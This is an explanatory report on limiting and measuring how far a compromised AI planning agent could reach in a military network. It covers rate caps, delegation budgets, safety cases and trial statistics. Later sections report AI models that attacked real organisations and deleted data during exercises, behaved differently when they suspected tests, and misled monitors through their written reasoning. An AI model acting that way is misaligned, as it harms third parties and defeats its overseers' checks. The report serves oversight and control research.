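A force that adopts such limits needs to know whether they work. In *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring*, a MITRE report, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2018) advise choosing a measure according to the decision it has to support, the kind of system and the aspect of resiliency at stake. They also advise adapting the measure to the system and writing down how to collect the data, so that others can repeat the measurement. Their companion report, *Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog* (2018), has nearly 500 entries, and RAND (2020) developed another set of measures to inform the US Air Force's decisions about buying weapon systems.

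Five measures matter most for one node's reach. Suppose the planning agent starts acting against its owners at 08:00. An alarm sounds at 10:00. At 10:30 staff identify the problem and decide to cut the agent off, and by 10:45 they have isolated it.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mission function kept | Output during the compromise, divided by normal output over the same period | 9 of 12 patrols, or 75% |
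| Time to detect | From the start of the compromise to the first alarm | 2 hours |
| Time to assess | From the alarm to a finished judgement of the damage | 30 minutes |
| Time to isolate | From the decision to isolate to complete isolation | 15 minutes |
| Systems reached before isolation | Other systems under the intruder's control when isolation is complete | 3 |

The catalogue defines time to isolate as starting at the decision to isolate. A team that reported only this figure would report 15 minutes when the intruder had 2 hours and 45 minutes. The catalogue also has two checks on whether the isolation worked, which count the isolated systems still reachable from elsewhere on the network and the systems outside the isolated group that the intruder takes afterwards. To estimate command reach, the assessor should add the number of units that received tasks before isolation.

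Time to detect is the hardest to measure in a real intrusion, because nobody may know when the intrusion began. Bodeau and colleagues note that such measures are easiest to take in a simulation or on a test range, where the start time is known. The meaning of a result also depends on the setting, since a laboratory test shows how fast the equipment can be and an exercise shows how fast the staff are when using it.

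### The Army's experiments with a damaged vehicle

The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to measure, in repeatable experiments, the share of mission function a vehicle keeps under cyberattack. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a test-bed in which a stand-in vehicle tries to make a delivery while malware sends messages meant to slow it down. The vehicle carries software that defends it without human help. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) calls these defences, together with the physical features that help the vehicle recover, "bonware".

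*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes an experiment with an attack on the controller of a vehicle's engine cooling fan. Once active, the attack prevented the controller from switching the fan off, which left the vehicle running below its normal performance. The researchers simulated these effects and used no real malware. During each 800-second run, the bonware monitored the coolant temperature for anything abnormal.

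They define functionality, *F(t)*, as the rate at which the vehicle accomplishes its mission at time *t*. Resilience is the total over the run, divided by the length of the mission, *T*, so that missions of different lengths are comparable. If normal functionality counts as 1,

$$R=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T F(t)\,dt$$

In a hypothetical run, the vehicle works at half its normal rate for 400 of the 800 seconds, so its resilience is (400 + 0.5 × 400)/800 = 0.75. If the bonware had restored the normal rate after 100 seconds, resilience would be about 0.94. Resilience therefore increases with faster recovery as well as with less damage.

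For a mission with several objectives, the researchers combine the separate resiliences by taking their root mean square, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This favours high values. A vehicle that fully achieves one of two equally important objectives and fails completely at the other scores 0.71, where a plain average would give 0.5, so a commander should also see the separate figures.

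The experiments concern one vehicle, so they can't show how many units a compromise could reach. The measure would also miss an intruder who kept everything running normally while sending an occasional false order. Bodeau and colleagues similarly object to relying on performance alone, because an adversary may be active inside a system for a long time before doing anything that disrupts its performance.

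### Rights that can only shrink

AI agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and a helper with all its caller's rights is as dangerous as the caller. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes that software outside the agents should determine each helper's rights. A helper gets only the rights that both its caller and its own role allow, and any combination of actions forbidden to the caller is also forbidden to the helper.

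Each chain of agents also has a budget that limits how many times agents may pass the work on, the total impact, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains and the amount of computing. These limits can fall along the chain but never rise. Administrators give each resource an impact score from 0 to 1, and using the resource subtracts that score from the budget.

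Muruaga's containment theorem covers the resources an agent could still affect. Let *R(pᵢ)* be the resources that agent *i* in the chain has rights to, *b(r)* the impact score of resource *r*, and *βᵢ* and *sᵢ* the agent's impact ceiling and the impact already spent when the work reaches it. Its blast radius is

$$B(p_i)=R(p_i)\cap\{r : b(r)\le \beta_i-s_i\}$$

and the theorem is that the blast radius never grows when an agent passes work on:

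$$B(p_i)\subseteq B(p_{i-1})$$

The proof shows that neither part of the definition can grow when a caller hands work to a helper. The helper's rights are a subset of its caller's. Its budget ceiling is no higher and the amount already used is no lower, so its remaining budget can't be larger, and any resource that exceeds the caller's remaining budget also exceeds the helper's. The same reasoning applies at every later handover.

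The result depends on four assumptions:

- Every handover narrows the rights, and the agents can't interfere with the calculation.
- A helper inherits everything its caller has already spent.
- Each resource has the same impact score throughout the chain.
- The intruder can't take over the software that enforces the limits or forge its signatures.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet in a military network. If the enforcing software ran on the data layer, where the planning agent has administrator rights, the theorem would give no protection.

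The theorem's blast radius is also a list of resources, which an assessor shouldn't mistake for the total number of units an agent can task. Suppose tasking a unit counts 0.05 toward an agent's ceiling, and the planning agent's ceiling is 0.6, enough for 12 units. Muruaga's suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, so a helper gets 0.42. If the planning agent has already tasked four units, that uses 0.2 and leaves the helper 0.22, enough for four more. But if the helper has rights over all 40 units, its blast radius includes all 40, because 0.22 is enough to task any one of them.

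The theorem follows only a single chain, so the assessor has to check what happens when one agent calls several helpers at once. Five helpers with separate, unused budgets of 0.42 could each task eight units, and together they could task the whole force, so they need to draw on one shared budget.

Muruaga tested the limits by inserting the malicious action himself, so the results didn't depend on whether an AI model resisted manipulation. Across four kinds of office work, attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the limits and never succeeded with them. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unauthorised changes, such as a false calendar entry. In a separate benchmark, however, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still worked, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. This result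 matters more for command reach, since a false order to a unit is usually a single permitted action.

A second approver can cover some of those cases. Muruaga scores each action by how irreversible it is, how widely its effects spread and how sensitive the data are. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval that covers only that action with those exact details. An officer's approval of a patrol along the coast would not authorize one across the border. The officer still has to judge the request on independent information, as with any advice from the agent.

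Muruaga's budgets also cover only one session, and an attack split between two sessions got through in his tests. An agent that plans around the clock would get a new budget with each session, so the force needs an hourly limit as well.

### Capping how fast one node can task units

Through its own orders and people's acceptance of its plans, the planning agent can affect at most 34 units. Suppose the force lets the agent originate tasks for no more than 3 new units an hour. If *T* is the number of hours until someone detects the compromise and cuts the agent off, the most units it can affect is

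$$E(T)=\min(34,\;3T)$$

| Hours until detection | No cap | 3 new units an hour | 1 new unit an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 34 | 18 | 6 |
| 12 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| 48 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

The cap is keeping 28 units out of the agent's control at 2 hours and none at 12 hours, so its usefulness depends on how quickly the force detects the agent. The contractor's agent on a Pentagon network reportedly ran for two months, and neither cap in the table would have made any difference over that period.

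The table assumes immediate isolation, but staff in the earlier example needed another 45 minutes after the alarm, which would raise the exposure from 6 units to 8. If the hourly allowance resets at the start of each clock hour, the agent could task three units at 09:59, three more at 10:00 and another three at 11:00, or nine in just over an hour. Allowing one unit every 20 minutes avoids this.

A cap also forces an intruder to choose between speed and stealth. An agent that suddenly asks for 34 units will run into the limit, and the refusals can set off an alarm. An intruder who stays under the limit can avoid this but has to wait.

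The cap works only if it counts tasks by originator, meaning the node where the plan began. Orders that an officer issues after accepting the agent's plan have to count against the agent. Otherwise the cap covers only the four uncrewed aircraft that the agent can task directly. The cap also has to run on a system that neither the agent nor the control systems can change. Individual aircraft can't enforce it, because they have no data on how many other units have received tasks.

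A cap on the number of units treats every task alike, so it would allow a single order to fire on friendly troops. The force could instead limit total harm per hour, using the weights from the hazard analysis. With a limit of 1.5 per hour, the agent could send three unarmed aircraft with a weight of 0.5 each, but only one armed aircraft with a weight of 1.0.

### What the limits cost

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, write that tighter containment limits both the damage an agent can do and its usefulness. They recommend the tightest limits under which the agent can still do its job. Muruaga measured the loss of usefulness on office tasks. His limits lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those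 actions outright.

The cap could do much more harm in combat. Tasking 34 units through the agent would take more than 11 hours under the cap, far too long during an air raid. The cap applies only to the agent, so staff can still task units themselves, but only if they have kept enough people and practice to plan by hand. If commanders lift the cap in emergencies, a compromised agent could fake one to get it lifted. The officer who lifts it should therefore first confirm the raid from a source that the agent can't write to.

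Staff under pressure may also bypass the limits. If an officer copies the agent's plan and enters it as her own, the record of where it came from is lost and those units no longer count toward the cap. The force can look for this by comparing orders entered under officers' names with the agent's recent plans. Approvals can also become a weaker check, since Huang and Zhou warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Muruaga suggests a threshold that sends fewer than 15% of actions to a person, but for a force that issues 200 orders a day, that could still mean almost 30 requests.

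The measures can improve while the force stays just as exposed. Bodeau and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 100, built from expert judgements on a scale from 0 to 5 and weighted by importance. Suppose a force gives the objective "continue" a weight of 5 and a mark of 4, and the objective "constrain" a weight of 3 and a mark of 2. If the score is a simple weighted average, it comes to 65. Raising the mark for "continue" to 5 lifts the score to 77.5, although a compromised agent could still command as many units as before. Bodeau and colleagues say that scores from different programmes aren't comparable, and they warn that a single figure can encourage people to comply with the scoring system instead of managing the risk.

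Average detection time can also mislead, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody found. If testers carry out ten mock intrusions and defenders find six of them after 2 hours each, the average is 2 hours, which suggests an exposure of 6 units under the cap. But in the other four, the agent could have reached all 34 units, so the average exposure across all ten is (6 × 6 + 4 × 34)/10, or about 17 units.

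## Using the estimate to support a safety claim about an AI agent

A commander who has capped the planning agent's tasking rate and practised cutting it off may need to tell a superior or an ally how far the agent could reach. The commander can do this with an assurance claim, which is a stated conclusion about a system's safety, backed by an argument and evidence that others can check. A safety case is the document that sets out the claim, argument and evidence. British law has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

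### What a safety case contains

The claim states what is true of the system, under what conditions and for how long. The argument splits this claim into smaller ones and explains why it follows if they are all true. Evidence, such as a calculation, a test result or an inspection record, supports each smaller claim. The argument also includes a list of assumptions, which it relies on without proof.

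A good case also lists its defeaters, the findings that would overturn it. If the claim is that one node can task no more than six units, a test in which seven units accept its orders would show that the claim is false. An unlisted server in the control room would mean that the inventory behind the claim was wrong. If the testers attacked last year's software, their results may be accurate and still not support the claim.

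The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this structure. It examines whether the company's AI models could cause serious harm by acting against their developers' wishes, and divides the case into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The company's stated confidence varies by claim, and it lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

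Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders find gaps in it. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### What the rules ask for

US military rules rely more on tests and approvals than on safety arguments. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use. But the directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it might not cover a planning agent that tasks unarmed aircraft. Separately, any software that joins a US military network needs an authorisation to operate, which an official grants after reviewing a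 security assessment.

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 comes closest to requiring a safety case of this kind. It requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It could apply to a system that contains an AI agent, though it wasn't written for one.

Civilian AI law mostly concerns the companies that build models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. None of these rules requires a limit on the number of units one agent could task, so a commander who wants such a limit has to write the safety claim.

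### A sample claim for the planning agent

The claim might read: "No more than 6 of 40 units can be tasked through this agent before it is isolated."

Suppose the imagined force has restricted the agent's rights and links as described earlier and has repaired the known weaknesses in the control systems. The cap allows the agent one new unit every 20 minutes, and orders that officers issue after accepting its plans count toward the cap.

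The agent can still affect 34 units, so the claim depends on how quickly staff isolate it. If its first task goes out the moment it turns against its owners, the sixth goes out 100 minutes later and the seventh at two hours. Staff must therefore isolate it in under two hours. The response in the earlier example took 2 hours and 45 minutes, which would be too slow.

The claim's terms also need defining. "Tasked through this agent" has to include orders that people issue because of the agent's plans, as the cap does. "Isolated" has to mean that the agent is offline and that staff have removed its plans from shared files, since an officer could otherwise still act on one.

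The assessor can then break the claim into eight sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Source | Main way to check it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known weakness lets an intruder at the agent take over a control system | Attack graph | Computation | A weakness that the scanner missed |
| No login within the agent's reach opens a control system | Identity graph | Computation | A password saved in a forgotten file |
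| No permitted pairing lets a unit receive the agent's tasks outside the cap | Map of changing links | Computation | Pairing software that breaks its own rules |
| Only the 4 uncrewed aircraft obey the agent without a person's approval | Authority graph | Test | A battery crew that skips the second officer |
| The agent can't change the cap or get round it | Limits on reach | Test | A task sent under another node's name |
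| Staff isolate the agent in under two hours | Limits on reach | Test | An intruder who avoids setting off alarms |
| The list of units, systems and links is complete | Dependency map and inventory | Judgement | A flash drive that staff carry between networks |
| Orders based on the agent's plans count against the cap | Influence estimate | Judgement | An officer who enters a plan as her own |

A program can check the sub-claims marked "computation" in seconds, but only for the links that somebody listed. The assessor has to judge whether the list is complete by deciding when more searching is unlikely to find more links.

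Only a test can show how long staff take to notice a compromise, or whether a tired crew waits for the second officer, but it can't show how officers will behave in a war, when the quickest way to get around the cap would be to enter the agent's plan as their own.

The whole safety claim can fail if one sub-claim fails. For example, an intruder who finds a new weakness in the tasking server can order the four uncrewed aircraft from that server under another node's name. The cap won't count those aircraft, so the agent's plans could still task six other units within two hours, for a total of ten.

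A claim can also be weak even when each of its sub-claims is strong. If each of the eight sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

The sample claim, like the cap, covers only the number of units, not how much harm each order could do. A commander worried about harm needs a separate claim based on the hazard analysis, such as that the onboard boundary keeps every uncrewed aircraft in its permitted airspace. Engineers can test that claim by sending the aircraft routes that leave that airspace.

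### How much a clean set of trials proves

Suppose testers take control of the agent's login and try to task a seventh unit before staff isolate the agent. They fail in all 20 trials. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare success might not occur in so few trials.

If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

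$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials with no breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Testing time at two hours a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | 40 hours |
| 59 | About 5% | 118 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 600 hours |

Each tighter bound requires far more testing than the last, and 300 trials would take 25 days around the clock. One breach in 59 trials would raise the bound to about 8%, and the testers would then need 93 trials in total, with no further breaches, to get back to 5%.

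Trials alone can't support an absolute limit such as "no more than 6". After 59 clean trials, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that the limit would hold in at least 95% of compromises like those tested. But an enemy may get more than one attempt. If the true rate of exceeding the limit were 5%, an enemy who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be 18%.

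These figures assume that the trials are independent samples of what the force will face. That assumption fails when adversaries adapt. Testers change their approach after failing, and a real enemy will look for the attack that works best instead of picking one at random. Suppose 290 of 300 clean trials used stolen passwords and the other 10 used false plans to deceive officers. The 1% bound applies only to that mixture. If an enemy used false plans every time, only ten of the trials would be relevant, and the bound would be 26%. Repeating a scripted attack against unchanged software adds almost no evidence, because it will probably fail in the same way each time.

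The agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. METR (2026) saw a risk that such awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but oversteps its limits 30% of the time when it believes the situation is real. Each trial would then have a 3% chance of revealing a breach, and the agent would have a 54% chance of passing 20 trials. If it passed them all, the assessor would report an upper bound of 14% when the true rate was 30%. More trials would eventually expose this agent, but not one that recognised every test and behaved perfectly during them all.

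Testers can avoid much of this problem by operating the agent's login themselves, because a working cap will block the seventh task no matter who sends it. The problem remains when they are testing how the agent itself behaves, such as whether it would write a false plan to deceive an officer.

### Anthropic's models and the open internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that an assumption about isolation had failed in its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer assessment of why the models behaved as they did.

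All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside company. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

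A safety case for those exercises could have included the sub-claim "the model can't reach outside systems", with the design of the test environment as evidence. Calculating reach from that design would have correctly given zero. The mistake was in a setting, much like the router error in AISI's test network.

Anthropic then had trouble establishing which tests the mistake had affected. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January but came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The sample claim requires isolation in under two hours, so a delay of about seven months is a serious warning, although Anthropic was running tests and not guarding a weapon system.

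The assessment also tested whether monitors would have caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the figure rose to about 50%. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An assessor should therefore give little credit to an alarm that relies on the planning agent's own explanation of its orders.

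These incidents suggest that an agent may act more recklessly when it suspects a test, although the usual worry is that agents behave better in tests. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. The assessor therefore can't correct a trial result by assuming that the bias runs in one direction.

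Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That supports the use of boundaries, provided somebody checks them. But a boundary can also fail without a configuration mistake. According to Anthropic's July disclosure, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment earlier that month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

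### When safety depends on limited abilities

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models' misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess. They based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on confidence in the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

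The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also relied partly on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities when it agreed that the model's sabotage risk was low.

This reason for confidence weakens as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of about tenfold a year.

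Limits on ability are also becoming hard to measure. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor who plans to revise a safety case when the agent reaches some level of ability might learn too late that it has done so.

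Some sub-claims about the planning agent depend more than others on the limits of its abilities. The onboard boundary works however capable the agent becomes, but a more capable agent might find a new weakness in the tasking server, write a more persuasive false plan or hide from the monitoring staff. AISI's tests of successive OpenAI models suggest that clean trials with an old model are poor evidence about its replacement.

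The claim should name the model and software version it covers, and lapse when either changes. The force could keep the evidence about the onboard boundary, but it would have to repeat the trials that depend on the attacker's skill, using attackers at least as capable as the new model.

### Is a bound on reach worth having?

Supporters of such a bound value it because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives, which are hard to establish even after an incident. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The bound applies equally to an agent that is reckless, faulty or under an intruder's control.

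*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for placing limits outside the agent. It proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof constructs an agent that runs another program internally and performs a forbidden action only if that program finishes. A general checker would therefore have to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result doesn't prevent an assessor from verifying a particular simple agent. Software outside the agent can also check each order as it arrives and refuse forbidden ones without predicting what the agent will do next.

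Shi and colleagues think fixed permissions are not enough, because an agent can use the same permission well or badly. An agent allowed to read email could use that access to summarise a meeting or to extract password-reset links. They propose allowing an action only when trust in the agent's information and intentions exceeds the action's risk by a set margin. This could block some harmful orders that a cap would allow, but safety would again depend on judging whether the agent can be trusted.

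Critics object that a bound that depends on incomplete maps and on people's behaviour gives false confidence. The worm of 2008 crossed into networks that people thought were separate, and Anthropic's models found a connection that was not supposed to exist. A figure like "6 of 40" also looks more certain than it is. If commanders respond to the claim by giving the agent more permissions or cutting the staff who can plan by hand, the force could end up more exposed than before.

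Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The science therefore doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A claim about reach is narrower and easier to check than one about an AI system's intentions, but the parts that rest on judgement also can't be cleanly verified.

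The supporters are right about the limits that equipment enforces, such as the cap and the onboard boundary. The critics are right that those limits protect only against orders that pass through them. A bound is still worth having if the commander sees the number that would replace it when an assumption fails:

| What fails | Units that could receive tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| An intruder takes over the tasking server | 10 |
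| An unlisted AI agent passes the plans to officers in the ships' chain of command | 12 |
| Staff need 12 hours to isolate the agent | 34 |
| Officers enter the agent's plans as their own | 34 |

In the third row, the 6 ships are outside the cap and add to the 6 units inside it. The two failures that expose 34 units both concern what staff do under pressure, so this commander would gain more from isolation drills and checking where orders originate than from another network scan.
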